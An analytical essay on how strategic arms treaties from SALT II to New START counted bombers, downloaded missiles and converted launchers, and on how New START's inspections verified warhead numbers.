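American officials had argued for decades that bombers deserved lenient counting. Bombers are slower than missiles, their crews can turn back, and they would have to get through air defences that no treaty limited. Brookings (2016) gives a bomber's flight time as eight to ten hours, against 15 to 30 minutes for a ballistic missile. In *New START*, the former US diplomat Pifer (2010) attributes START I's low bomber counts to American pressure in the negotiations.

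This comparison came from a worry about surprise attack. A government that expects to lose its silos within half an hour may feel pressure to launch first, while one that sees bombers coming has hours to decide. On this view, an arms treaty should steer both sides towards bombers, and it can do so by attributing few weapons to each one.

The argument about air defences is weaker for bombers carrying cruise missiles than for other bombers. Their crews could launch from a distance, and Huisken thought that small, low-flying missiles had a good chance of getting through. The missiles were still slow, taking almost four hours to cover 2,000 miles. START I's counting rules fit this difference fairly well, since they counted ten warheads for a bomber that could launch from a distance and one for a bomber that had to fly closer to its target.

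The START I discount was a strategic preference that the United States bargained for, and the Soviet Union obtained the same fraction for its own bombers. Verification does not explain the discount. The article that attributed ten warheads to each of the first 150 American bombers counted any further ones at the load for which they were equipped. If the parties could establish that number for the 151st aircraft, they could have done so for the first. START II, signed only seventeen months after START I, set out a table of full loads and a procedure for checking it.

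New START's rule had more to do with verification. Pifer writes that counting actual loads would not have worked because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* also notes that both sides usually keep these weapons in storage. Inspectors would therefore have counted zero, and that count would have gone out of date as soon as ground crews started loading weapons from a bunker on the same base.

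Hans Kristensen (2010) of the Federation of American Scientists reported, citing US officials, that Washington wanted to count real bomber weapons but Russia would not accept inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. In *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also says that Russia refused, but is less sure why. It suggests that Moscow may simply not have regarded stored weapons as deployed, and so saw no reason to start counting them.

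Whatever the reason, the refusal to give inspectors access ruled out counting real weapons, but it did not require counting each bomber as one weapon. The negotiators could have reused START II's table of equipped loads, which inspectors could check without entering a bunker. Kristensen asked why they had not picked ten, as in START I, or 12, which he gave as the medium load of the two countries' bombers. Pifer, who supported the treaty, called the choice of one "somewhat arbitrary".

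A full count of the weapons bombers could carry would have been hard to fit under New START's limit of 1,550 warheads. Ford (2010), in *The “New START” Agreement*, calculated that the 60 American bombers then available for nuclear missions (44 B-52s and 16 B-2s) could carry 1,136 weapons. Counting them all would have left only 414 warheads for all American land-based and submarine missiles, while counting one per bomber left 1,490.

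### The dispute over hidden warheads

The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010) announced a limit on Russian nuclear weapons about 30 percent lower than that of the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which allowed each side up to 2,200 deployed warheads. For the Moscow Treaty, the United States had counted the weapons on its bombers and in storage areas at bomber bases. Kristensen applied New START's rule to the forces of 2010 to see how much of the reduction came from the change in counting.

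| | Estimated deployed warheads, with bomber weapons | Total under the New START rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

He called the rule "fake". A base with 22 nuclear B-52s would count as 22 warheads even if its bunkers held hundreds, and Russia's Engels base would count as 36 for its 36 bombers. He expected that the two countries could deploy about as many strategic warheads as the Moscow Treaty had permitted. Ford reached a similar result for the United States, where full bomber loads plus one warhead on each of 450 land-based and 336 submarine missiles would total 1,922 warheads. He said he was not complaining, since he cared more about openness between the two countries than about numerical limits.

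Kristensen also pointed out that New START had no separate ceiling for missile warheads. A country could use the room that bombers left under the warhead limit to put more warheads on fast missiles, which defeats the purpose of favouring slow aircraft. START I had partly prevented this by allowing no more than 4,900 of the 6,000 permitted warheads on ballistic missiles.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that neither country had weapons on its bombers from day to day, so counting one warhead per bomber overstated the number deployed if "deployed" meant loaded. It conceded that the rule undercounted if "deployed" also covered weapons at active bomber bases. It argued that satellites could still count the aircraft, and that the United States had learned a good deal from fifteen years of START I about what Russian bombers could carry.

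Defenders also pointed to precedent. Jeffrey Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *Prague Treaty Cuts Are Modest, Real* (2010), wrote that START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START had one thing in common, which was that none of them counted actual bomber loads. He recalled General Colin Powell telling Congress that 6,500 accountable warheads under START I would mean 9,500 real ones. (START I's final ceiling was 6,000.)

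START I also counted fewer bomber weapons than the aircraft could carry, but New START went much further. START I would have attributed 456 warheads to the 60 bombers in Ford's example, ten for each B-52 and one for each B-2. That is 40 percent of the 1,136 they could carry, while the 60 warheads New START attributed to them are about 5 percent. The argument that bombers are not loaded day to day is stronger, because New START also counted only the warheads that were on missiles. By that standard, an empty bomber hardly matters. But a ceiling meant to guard against breakout has to include weapons stored in a bunker beside the runway, and for that purpose Kristensen's totals are the better guide.

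### Did the discount change what the two sides deployed?

Counting fewer weapons than bombers can carry gives a government a reason to put weapons on bombers. Under START I, 100 attributed warheads covered ten Peacekeeper missiles carrying 100 warheads, ten American cruise-missile bombers carrying up to 200, or 100 B-2s, which START II later listed at 16 weapons each. SALT II also set aside 120 vehicles, and START I 1,100 warheads, that a side could use only for bombers once it had reached its missile limit.

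Huisken thought the incentive would work on the Soviet Union, although Henry Kissinger had predicted in 1974 that Moscow would probably give up its bombers to fit under a common ceiling. Huisken argued that the limits of 1,320 and 1,200, which negotiators were discussing from September 1977, "virtually assured" that the Soviet Union would modernise its bombers and eventually fit them with long-range cruise missiles. In February 1979 American officials revealed that it had been testing an air-launched cruise missile over about 750 miles. But Huisken inferred that Moscow had committed itself to new cruise missiles in 1975 or 1976, before the rule was under discussion. If his dates are right, the rule may have encouraged the programme but didn't start it.

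Powell's figures show that American planners expected to use the START I discount. By July 2009, however, both countries had fewer warheads deployed than the treaty attributed to them. Pifer reports that START I attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which had about 2,200 deployed, and almost 3,900 to Russia, which analysts estimated had 2,600 to 2,700. These totals include missiles, so they do not measure the bomber discount separately.

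The clearest example of a counting rule changing where weapons were kept involves a rule with no discount. The United States counted weapons stored at bomber bases towards its Moscow Treaty limit, and Kristensen writes that it had therefore moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage, further from the aircraft, over the previous five years. New START removed this incentive because weapons at a base no longer affected the count.

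American planning for START II suggests what happens without the discount. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* (2000) describes a Pentagon plan to keep 75 B-52s, perhaps with 43 carrying eight cruise missiles each and 32 carrying 20 weapons each. These would have counted as 984 warheads. Under the proposed START III ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, officials expected to have at most 500 left for the B-52s after providing for missiles and B-2s.

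One option was to declare 75 B-52s at six weapons each, or 450 in total. But the conventional version of the cruise missile looked the same from the outside as the nuclear one, so a B-52 declared at six could have carried no more than six conventional missiles either. General Michael Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, told the Senate that the service needed "counting-rule relief". The United States and Russia never concluded START III, so this is evidence only of plans, but it shows that officials were ready to redesign bomber loads around an attributed number.

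New START's very low warhead count for bombers did not lead Washington to plan for more nuclear bombers. Pifer and Lewis both reported in 2010 that the Pentagon intended to convert some B-52s to conventional missions. Lewis's Arms Control Wonk article suggests that the discount had limited effect because each side could have no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a bomber counted toward that limit just as a missile did. A country near the limit gained nothing from the bomber's low warhead count unless it wanted the aircraft's larger load.

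Some critics feared a different shift, toward ballistic missiles carried by bombers. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* noted that New START dropped START I's ban on long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and that a Moscow publication had suggested building some. A bomber could have carried several of these fast missiles, each with several warheads, and still counted as one weapon. The argument that bombers are slow and recallable would not have applied to the missiles once released. SALT II had closed this gap in 1979 by counting each missile separately.

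## What happened to the count when a weapon was converted or unloaded?

The number attributed to a weapon depends on its type, but owners can alter weapons long after building them. A bomber can become a tanker, and a missile designed for three warheads can carry one. After such a change, the owner wants the count to fall, while the other side wants to know how quickly the owner could reverse it. START I set strict physical rules for these changes, which START II and New START later loosened. By 2018 the United States was meeting one of its New START limits partly through conversions that Russia refused to accept.

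### Tankers and submarine hunters

SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type as a heavy bomber. The Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty has one general exception, for aircraft with "functionally related observable differences". These were features that showed the aircraft could not do a heavy bomber's job and that national technical means could verify. New paint would not have qualified, because a repainted bomber can still drop bombs. Removing the wiring from a bomb bay might have disabled the aircraft, but it would not have qualified either, because satellites could not have seen the change.

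The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, which Americans called the Bison, as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight. The general rule covered these tankers too, because the Myasishchev was also a Soviet bomber. The Soviet Union promised to give all 31 the required differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force.

The negotiators were more lenient with the Tu-142, a submarine-hunting relative of the Tu-95 bomber. They agreed to treat it as a separate type in its existing anti-submarine configuration, and the Soviet Union did not have to alter it. Moscow could go on improving the aircraft for hunting submarines, but both sides stated that the exemption set no precedent. The United States obtained a similar exemption for 177 Atlas and Titan I missile launchers that were out of service and partly dismantled. Exempting items by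 name saves the cost of altering them, but it works only when both sides already know what the items are and how many exist.

SALT II set a lower standard for showing that some of a side's existing bombers did not carry long-range cruise missiles. Any difference visible from outside was enough, even one that did not affect what the aircraft could carry. Such a difference shows an analyst how the owner has classified the aircraft, but it does not stop the owner from equipping the aircraft differently later.

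### Taking warheads off missiles

START I let a country lower the number of warheads attributed to a missile by removing warheads from a whole group of missiles at once, a procedure called downloading. Article III of the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, sets conditions for downloading without giving reasons for them, but their likely purposes are fairly clear.

| Condition in START I | What it guarded against |
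|---|---|
| No more than 1,250 warheads removed at any one time | A large reserve of empty places that the owner could refill in a breakout |
| No more than 500 of these from types other than Minuteman III, and from at most two such types | Empty places spread across many kinds of missile |
| No more than four warheads off any one missile of these other types | A ten-warhead missile that counted as one or two |
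| One attributed number for each ICBM type at a base, and for each SLBM type in an ocean | Doubt about which load was legal on the missile that inspectors chose |
| A new platform for the warheads on every downloaded Minuteman III, and on other missiles after a cut of more than two | Quick reloading onto the old mounting places |
| No new ICBM type with more warheads than the lowest number given to a downloaded one, Minuteman III excepted, and the same for SLBMs | Recovering the warheads by building a different missile |

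The rule about bases made the small number of inspections more useful. Suppose a base had 150 Minuteman IIIs, half counted as three warheads and half as one. Inspectors who found three warheads on a missile would have had to know which half it belonged to before they could object. If every missile at the base counted as one, a second warhead on any of them would have been a violation.

The platform is the structure inside the nose cone that holds the reentry vehicles. A Minuteman III with one warhead on its old platform would have had two empty places, which a crew could fill with stored warheads. START I required the owner to destroy that platform and fit a new one, so going back to three warheads would have meant manufacturing another platform for each missile as well as finding the warheads.

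Downloading all 500 of the Minuteman IIIs that the United States declared in 1990 from three warheads to one would have worked like this:

1. The attributed total for the type falls from 1,500 warheads to 500.
2. The cut of 1,000 fits within the allowance of 1,250 and leaves 250.
3. The United States can spend some of the remainder on its 50 Peacekeepers. Taking four warheads off each, from ten to six, uses 200 more and leaves 50.
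4. It must destroy and replace the platforms on all 550 missiles. For Peacekeeper the reason is that the cut exceeds two warheads. For Minuteman III any cut is enough.
5. It must finish the Minuteman III cuts within seven years of the treaty's entry into force, which meant by December 2001.

The reduction was legally permanent, since the ban on raising attributed numbers applied here too. The owner also had to change whole bases at a time. At the invented base with 150 missiles, the count would have dropped from 450 to 150, and the owner could not legally have changed only some of the missiles.

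The Soviet Union had much less of its allowance left because it had already lowered the number of warheads attributed to each SS-N-18 by four, and the treaty counted those reductions against the allowance. With 224 of the missiles deployed in 1990, this used 896 of the 1,250 warheads and left 354 for other reductions.

### When a change took effect

Under START I, weapons tended to enter the count early and leave it late. A new silo counted as containing a missile, even if it was empty, once workers had finished digging and pouring its concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner. A silo converted for another missile type counted under that type when the first missile or training model went in, or when workers put the door back on. A submarine's tubes all changed type in the count together, when the yard had converted every tube and the submarine began its sea trials.

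A bomber converted to carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles moved to the higher category as soon as it left the workshop, but one converted to no longer carry them generally stayed in that category until the other side had inspected it or a 20-day inspection period ran out. The second kind of conversion would have cut an American B-52's count from ten attributed warheads to one, so the delay gave the Soviet side a chance to inspect the aircraft before the total fell by nine.

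Article V then prohibited reversing most of these changes. Owners could not restore nuclear equipment to a bomber after removing it, or put long-range nuclear cruise missiles back on a bomber that no longer carried them. They also could not move training aircraft to another category, or turn a former heavy bomber, meaning one converted out of that role altogether, back into a heavy bomber.

START I also required separate bases for bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, bombers with other nuclear weapons and bombers with only conventional weapons. Nuclear bomber weapons had to be stored at least 100 km from any base for conventional bombers. To rearm a conventional bomber secretly, a country would therefore have had to bring weapons to it over a long distance or fly it to a base where it did not belong. The treaty also limited conventional, training and former heavy bombers to 75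 in total, so illegally returning all of them to nuclear service would have added at most 75 aircraft.

### Empty silos that still counted

Under Article VII, launchers and bombers stayed in the count until their owner eliminated them, or otherwise removed them from the count, by the agreed procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the owner had to excavate a silo to at least eight metres deep or blow it up to at least six. For a submarine, it had to remove the whole missile section or cut out the tubes and the surrounding parts of the hull. For a bomber, it had to cut off the tail and wings and then cut the rest of the fuselage in two.

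Some retired weapons therefore continued to count for years. The United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place. Under START I, each submarine still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, for a total of 768 warheads, although none of the four carried ballistic missiles. The 50 Peacekeeper silos had been empty since 2005 but still counted as 500 warheads. Together, the submarines and silos made up more than a fifth of the 5,900 or so warheads that START I attributed to the United States in July 2009.

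Neither side could shorten the process by using its own method. The American government's commentary on the procedures, *Article-by-Article Analysis*, notes that the protocol had no procedure for bombers without tail sections, a description that fits the B-2. Such an aircraft had to stay in the count until the treaty's joint commission agreed on how to destroy it.

The rules for the missiles themselves were much less strict. A government could destroy its submarine missiles and silo-based ICBMs however it chose, as long as they became inoperable. Warheads were attributed through deployed launchers, so a spare missile in storage added nothing to the warhead total. Mobile ICBMs were subject to stricter rules because they do not need a fixed silo, so a hidden missile would have been more useful.

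### What START II relaxed

From 2003, START II would have banned land-based missiles with more than one attributed warhead. Downloading a missile to one warhead was an inexpensive way to keep it, and the treaty text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, made this easier. It lifted the limits of 1,250 and 500 and let each side remove five warheads instead of four from up to 105 ICBMs of one type. Russia needed to remove five to bring an SS-19 from six warheads down to one.

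The treaty also dropped the requirement to destroy the platform, so a Minuteman III could have kept all three mounting places and still counted as one warhead. The treaty still banned raising an attributed number or deploying more warheads than that number, but it no longer required a physical obstacle to reloading.

START II gave bombers similar relief. Each side could assign up to 100 of them to conventional missions without converting them, provided that they had never counted as cruise-missile bombers under START I. These bombers needed separate bases and a difference from nuclear bombers that satellites could see, and their crews could not train for nuclear missions. The owner could return a bomber to nuclear service after 90 days' notice, but could not then make it conventional again.

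Neither side ever tested these arrangements. They would have relied on warning time and on both governments keeping their word, at a time when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good.

### The 56 tubes and 41 bombers

Under New START, launchers and bombers still counted until their owner converted or eliminated them, but the procedures were far easier. According to the Congressional Research Service, a side could fill an unwanted silo with gravel. It could also disable some of a submarine's launch tubes without cutting them out of the hull, and keep the others working.

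The owner could also develop its own procedure. *New START ABA*, the American government's analysis of the treaty, explains that the owner had to notify the other side of the new method and discuss it in the joint commission if asked, but could use it without the other side's agreement. However, the analysis also says that a conversion must leave the item unable to use the missiles or nuclear weapons in question, and that the other side must be able to confirm the result.

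The United States needed conversions because New START limited launchers and bombers to 800 in total, whether or not they were deployed. The Arms Control Association explains this ceiling as a guard against breakout, since it kept either side from holding large numbers of empty launchers in reserve. Taking the missiles out of a submarine therefore did not lower the total. A State Department fact sheet, *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, confirms that the tubes of a submarine in overhaul still counted toward the 800.

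The American total fell from 848 in September 2016 (454 ICBM launchers, 320 submarine tubes and 74 bombers) to exactly 800 a year later. Kristensen (2017), in *New START Data*, attributes the last reductions to bombers losing their nuclear role and submarines losing launch tubes.

The navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all. The fullest public account is *New START controversies* (2018) by Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces. As he understands it, crews removed the gas generators, which eject the missile from its tube, and bolted the tube covers shut. The United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers. The Air Force has not described that work publicly, but Podvig guesses that it mainly involved the connection between a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism and the aircraft's equipment.

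When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia's Foreign Ministry objected that it could not confirm that the converted launchers and bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. In a comment carried by TASS, the Russian state news agency, the ministry said the United States had reached its targets partly through "incorrect manipulations". It also complained that the United States had renamed four launchers "training silos", a category that does not appear in the treaty, and stopped counting them.

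The accusations grew harsher over the next five years. MPR News' *Russian official* (2019) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, accused Washington of ignoring repeated requests for a verifiable way to rule out reconversion. In February 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) referred to the "illegitimate exclusion" of more than 100 American systems from the counting rules (the tubes, bombers and training silos add up to 101).

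According to Podvig, the United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that while the treaty was in force, Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes still could not launch missiles. The United States does not appear to have disputed that crews could undo the work.

Russia and the United States disagreed about the word "confirm". Russia took it to mean that it had to be satisfied that the weapons were disabled, while the United States took it to mean that Russia had to be able to see what the work had done. Podvig at first leaned toward Russia. He argued that a tube that could hold a missile again was really an empty launcher, and that the United States should fill it with concrete or do something similar. He added a correction after a reader pointed him to the protocol's list of procedures. The owner could choose any of them, and removing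 the gas generator appeared to qualify. He concluded that Russia's case was weaker than he had thought but still had some merit. He largely sided with the United States on the training silos because they could not launch anything, but he noted that START I had counted them.

The treaty's wording favours the United States. It allowed the conversion procedure, and the Congressional Research Service confirms that the other side had no right to reject such a procedure. Russia has a better argument about the ceiling's purpose. If the 800 limit existed to keep either side from holding spare launchers, then 56 tubes that needed only a new part and some unbolting to work again came close to that. Counting the 97 converted tubes and bombers would have put the American total at 897.

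Ryabkov claimed that the converted systems could carry 1,286 warheads in the worst case. Eight warheads for each of the 56 tubes and 20 for each of the 41 bombers would give 448 and 820, or 1,268 in total, which is close to his figure. Almost two-thirds of that total comes from the bombers, but New START would have counted each bomber as only one warhead had it remained nuclear. His figure therefore reflects what the bombers could carry, while the treaty's count would have risen by at most 489.

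Others doubted the dispute mattered much militarily. Podvig said the United States could add many warheads to its missiles with or without the tubes. In theory, raising 400 Minuteman IIIs from one warhead to three would add 800. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* treats complaints about irreversibility by U.S. and Russian officials as part of an effort to cast doubt on a treaty that was working.

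### Slow, costly or visible

All of these rules address the risk that a weapon is removed from the count and later returned to service. A lower count is credible when returning the weapon would be slow, expensive or visible to the other side. The treaties differed in how much they relied on delay, expense and visibility.

| Change that lowered the count | What reversing it would take | How the other side might notice |
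|---|---|---|
| Submarine tubes cut out under START I | Rebuilding the missile section | Satellites would see the submarine in a shipyard |
| Minuteman III downloaded under START I | A new platform and more warheads for each missile | Inspectors would find extra warheads |
| Minuteman III downloaded under START II | More warheads for each missile | Inspectors would find extra warheads |
| Bomber made conventional under START II | 90 days' notice | The notice itself, then a change in appearance and perhaps base |
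| Trident tube disabled under New START | A gas generator and an unbolted cover | Inspectors would find a working tube |
| B-52H made conventional under New START | Nuclear equipment refitted inside the aircraft | Inspectors would find the equipment, or the aircraft at a nuclear base |

Reversing the cuts to a submarine's hull would have been slow, costly and visible, so START I barely needed inspectors to check for it, but the owner lost the submarine. New START's procedures were much less burdensome for the owner but left more for inspectors to do. Podvig recalls that Russia itself had complained about the expense of START I's procedures, and he understands this to be one reason New START did not prescribe a single method.

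The rules for mobile missile launchers involve the same trade-off. START I required the owner to cut 0.78 metres off the vehicle's chassis, which made it too short to carry a missile. Under New START the owner still had to remove the launching equipment, but could keep the chassis whole and use the vehicle for other work if it painted the vehicle a different colour or pattern. Satellites can see the new paint, but it is easy to paint over.

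Slow reversal is valuable even when nobody is watching closely, because it gives the other side time to find out and respond. A rule that permits return with 90 days' notice provides the same delay only if the owner gives the notice. Under a compute cap, an operator's claim that it had taken chips out of a counted data centre would raise the same question of how quickly it could put them back. Selling the chips and dismantling the cooling plant would be better evidence of a slow reversal than locking the door.

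The American case for the Trident tubes depended on inspections, which stopped soon after the dispute began. The two sides agreed to suspend them in March 2020, during the coronavirus outbreak. Russia later withdrew its facilities from inspection, claiming that American restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension legally invalid. But the United States also stopped sending Russia its data in March 2023 and its notifications in June, including updates on the status of missiles and launchers, according to the State Department (2025).

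When New START expired in February 2026, TASS reported that Moscow considered neither side bound by any of the treaty's obligations. Bolts and the lack of gas generators were the barriers to putting missiles back in the 56 tubes, and Russia no longer had a treaty right to inspect the tubes.

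## What did it take to count the warheads actually on missiles?

New START's inspections were mainly meant to check how many warheads each missile actually carried, which satellites cannot see and no earlier treaty in the series had counted. The right to look at the Trident tubes was a small part of them. Each side declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile, and the other side could then arrive at a base at short notice, choose one missile and check its number. The inspections continued for about nine years, until March 2020.

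### Yes or no

START I had also let inspectors look under nose cones, but they only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than its attributed number. A START I inspection form on the U.S. Department of Defense website has a yes-or-no line for the team to record whether the missile's front section holds more reentry vehicles than the number of warheads attributed to it.

START I inspections could show that a missile carried more warheads than the treaty attributed to it, but they did not correct the total when it carried fewer. A Minuteman III counted as three warheads whether it carried three or one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), which supported the new treaty, the United States in 2009 had deployed fewer than 40 percent of the warheads that START I attributed to it. The treaty also assumed that nearly every submarine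 launch tube was full. As a result, according to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, some submarine missiles in a storage bunker counted as deployed while others beside them did not.

### A limit without a counting rule

The Moscow Treaty, signed in May 2002, dropped attribution. It limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, but it did not define "deployed" or explain how to count. The Congressional Research Service reports that each government used its own method. The United States included the weapons stored at its bomber bases, while Russia left out bomber weapons altogether. So 400 bombs stored at a bomber base would have counted as 400 warheads under the American method and none under the Russian one.

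The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own and required each side to report its warhead count only once, on 31 December 2012. START I's inspections still gave both governments some insight until that treaty expired in December 2009. For the next sixteen months, neither side could inspect the other's missiles. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, before the reporting date, and its inspections began that April.

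### Three limits

New START gave the two sides seven years to come within three limits.

| What counted | Limit |
|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 700 |
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber | 1,550 |
| All launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 |

A missile counted as deployed only while it was in its launcher. If a crew took it out for maintenance, the missile and its warheads no longer counted toward the first two totals, and the owner had five days to notify the other side. The launcher still counted toward the limit of 800.

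Under New START, each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, even if it held a conventional explosive. Missiles of the same type at the same base could carry different numbers of warheads, and the owner could change those numbers at any time, which START I's rules for downloading did not allow. The sample force of 84 missiles would have counted as 442 warheads under START I and as 354, its actual loading, under New START.

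### Opening a missile

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes how an inspection worked. A team of up to ten people flew to an agreed point of entry, and within four hours its leader named the base to be visited. Within another hour the host had to freeze that base, so crews could not open silo doors, mount or remove reentry vehicles, or send submarines to sea. The host had to get the team to the base within 24 hours after the leader named it.

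When the inspectors arrived, an escort gave the team leader a written list of how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile at the base. The leader chose a missile only after receiving the list, so the host had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open. The freeze barred the host from altering missiles to fit the list. The host also could not defeat the inspection by sending most of its missiles away. If fewer than half of a base's ICBMs were present, or fewer than 30 percent of a submarine base's missiles, the team could go elsewhere or go home without using up an inspection.

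At a missile field, the inspectors checked the silo's coordinates with a satellite receiver to confirm that the host had brought them to the right one. They watched the door open from no more than 50 metres away and kept the rim of the silo in view. They could look inside any vehicle that came near. The crew could detach the front section of the missile and drive it to a building for viewing, with the inspectors watching it all the way. Before the crew uncovered it, the inspectors could search the building for spare reentry vehicles and seal the exits.

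The host didn't have to show the reentry vehicles, whose shape could reveal something about the warheads inside. Out of the inspectors' sight, the crew put a rigid cone or a soft cover over each one. Inspectors could see the covers beforehand and measure the rigid ones, presumably to ensure that one cover could not hide two reentry vehicles. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from within five metres and count the covered shapes. Afterwards the team could look under the missile's shroud and around the site for anything the crew had removed.

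Some missiles also carried decoys or ballast, which did not count as warheads. If the inspectors questioned whether one of these objects was non-nuclear, the host had to satisfy them that it was, and could use a neutron detector to do so. The team measured the background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile and calculated a threshold from it. They then took two readings close to the object. If the average of the two was no higher than the threshold, they recorded the object as non-nuclear.

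The team could take as long as necessary to count the warheads. It then had 24 hours to check the spare missiles at the base and one launcher that the host had declared empty. If the launcher held a missile, the team could count that missile's warheads too.

### Ten missiles a year

New START let each side make 18 inspections a year. Ten were at operating bases, where the team could check one missile or up to three bombers. The other eight were at places such as storage depots, test ranges and conversion sites. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, an American tally from October 2012, lists 14 American inspections and 12 Russian ones so far that treaty year. Nine of the American inspections and seven of the Russian ones were at operating bases.

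A short calculation shows why checking only ten missiles in a force of several hundred could deter false declarations. Suppose a country has 400 missiles, 50 at each of eight bases, and declares one warhead on each. It secretly puts three warheads on some of them, so each of those missiles carries two undeclared warheads. Over a year, the other side visits every base once and two of them a second time, checking one randomly chosen missile on each visit.

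If the country overloads 40 missiles, five at each base, an inspector has a 90 percent chance of missing them on any one visit. The chance of missing them on all ten visits in a year is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of finding one that year. Over three years, the chance of missing them falls to 0.9^30, or about 4 percent.

| Overloaded missiles | Hidden warheads | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance of discovery in three years |
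|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 18% | 45% |
| 40 | 80 | 65% | 96% |
| 80 | 160 | 89% | over 99% |
| 160 | 320 | over 99% | almost certain |

The 16 hidden warheads in the top row are about 1 percent of the 1,550 limit, hardly enough to justify the risk. Hiding 160 would give the country a 10 percent advantage, but inspectors would probably find out within a year. A cheating country's best plan is to spread the overloaded missiles evenly across its bases, because if it overloaded every missile at one base, a single visit there would expose the cheating.

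Real inspectors would have done somewhat worse, because they also wanted to visit bomber bases. With seven visits to missile bases instead of ten, their chance in a year of catching the country with 40 overloaded missiles falls from 65 to 52 percent. But they needed to find only one extra reentry vehicle to contradict a written declaration. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports a similar argument by Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations. He told the Senate that each side would know the other had a good chance of uncovering discrepancies.

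Sampling works best against a false declaration that stays false for months, and offers much less protection against a sudden breakout. Ten inspections a year come about five weeks apart, so a government that had decided to abandon the limits could add warheads to its missiles between visits or refuse to admit the next team.

### Fitting 700 missiles and bombers under 1,550 warheads

Attributed numbers became harder to use as warhead limits fell. The American plan that the Congressional Research Service describes included 240 deployed Trident missiles, 60 bombers and 400 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each, for a total of 700 missiles and bombers. START I attributed eight warheads to each Trident missile, so the submarines alone would have counted as 1,920 warheads, above New START's limit of 1,550. Under New START, the whole force fits within that limit if the Tridents carry about four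 and a half warheads each on average. The navy could therefore spread its warheads over many submarines without the empty places counting toward the limit.

The exact count left out the warheads that could fill those empty places. Loading all 240 Tridents with eight warheads each would add 830, and the Minuteman IIIs could in theory take another 800. The United States could have roughly doubled its deployed warheads without adding a missile, provided it had enough warheads in storage. The Arms Control Association notes that New START did not limit or track warheads once crews had removed them from missiles.

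Both governments accepted this risk partly because they knew each other's forces much better than they had in 1991. American inspectors had watched Russian missiles enter and leave service for fifteen years. The Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but by 2010 Russia was adding fewer than ten, according to the Congressional Research Service. Washington therefore worried less about a hidden reserve. Both presidents had also asked their negotiators for a simpler and cheaper system than START I's.

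Counting warheads directly also made missile tests less important for verification. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that New START, unlike START I, did not need the radio data from test flights. The treaty allowed the two sides to exchange data on up to five launches a year, but they did so for only one.

### Serial numbers and notices

To choose a missile fairly, inspectors needed to know which missiles existed and where they were. START I had recorded serial numbers only for mobile ICBMs. New START extended these "unique identifiers" to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber under the treaty. A shared database listed where each one was, and inspectors could read the numbers on the chosen missile and on all the spare missiles at a base.

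The owner had to notify the other side whenever it put a missile into a launcher, took one out or moved one between declared sites. It also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, so that satellites could watch it leave. It could keep spare missiles only at declared sites, and they could spend no more than 30 days in transit. A missile that turned up somewhere else, or whose number did not match the database, would have been evidence of a violation even if nobody had counted the whole stock.

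These records partly replaced a more intrusive arrangement. Under START I, American inspectors had permanently monitored the gates of the Votkinsk plant, where Russia built mobile missiles. The Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring, and Russia refused to restore it. By then the work had become dull, and one inspector recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, but they checked much of what the 28 had because each visit to an operating base combined two kinds of START I inspection. There were also fewer sites to inspect. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 35 in Russia, compared with about 70 across the former Soviet Union under START I.

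### After the inspectors stayed home

The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 and never resumed them, but in February 2021 they extended New START for five years, the longest extension it allowed. The warhead limit remained in force, and for the next two years the two sides still had to exchange data, but neither could verify it at the other's missile bases. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that both came to rely largely on their own intelligence. Russia's suspension of the treaty in February 2023, and the American response, then ended the data exchange too.

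Each side could still use satellites to count the other's silos, submarine hatches and bombers, and so judge reasonably well how it stood against the limits of 700 and 800. Satellites offered no comparable check on the limit of 1,550 warheads. An attributed count would have been easier to verify, though it too would have lost its check against missiles carrying more warheads than the number attributed to them.

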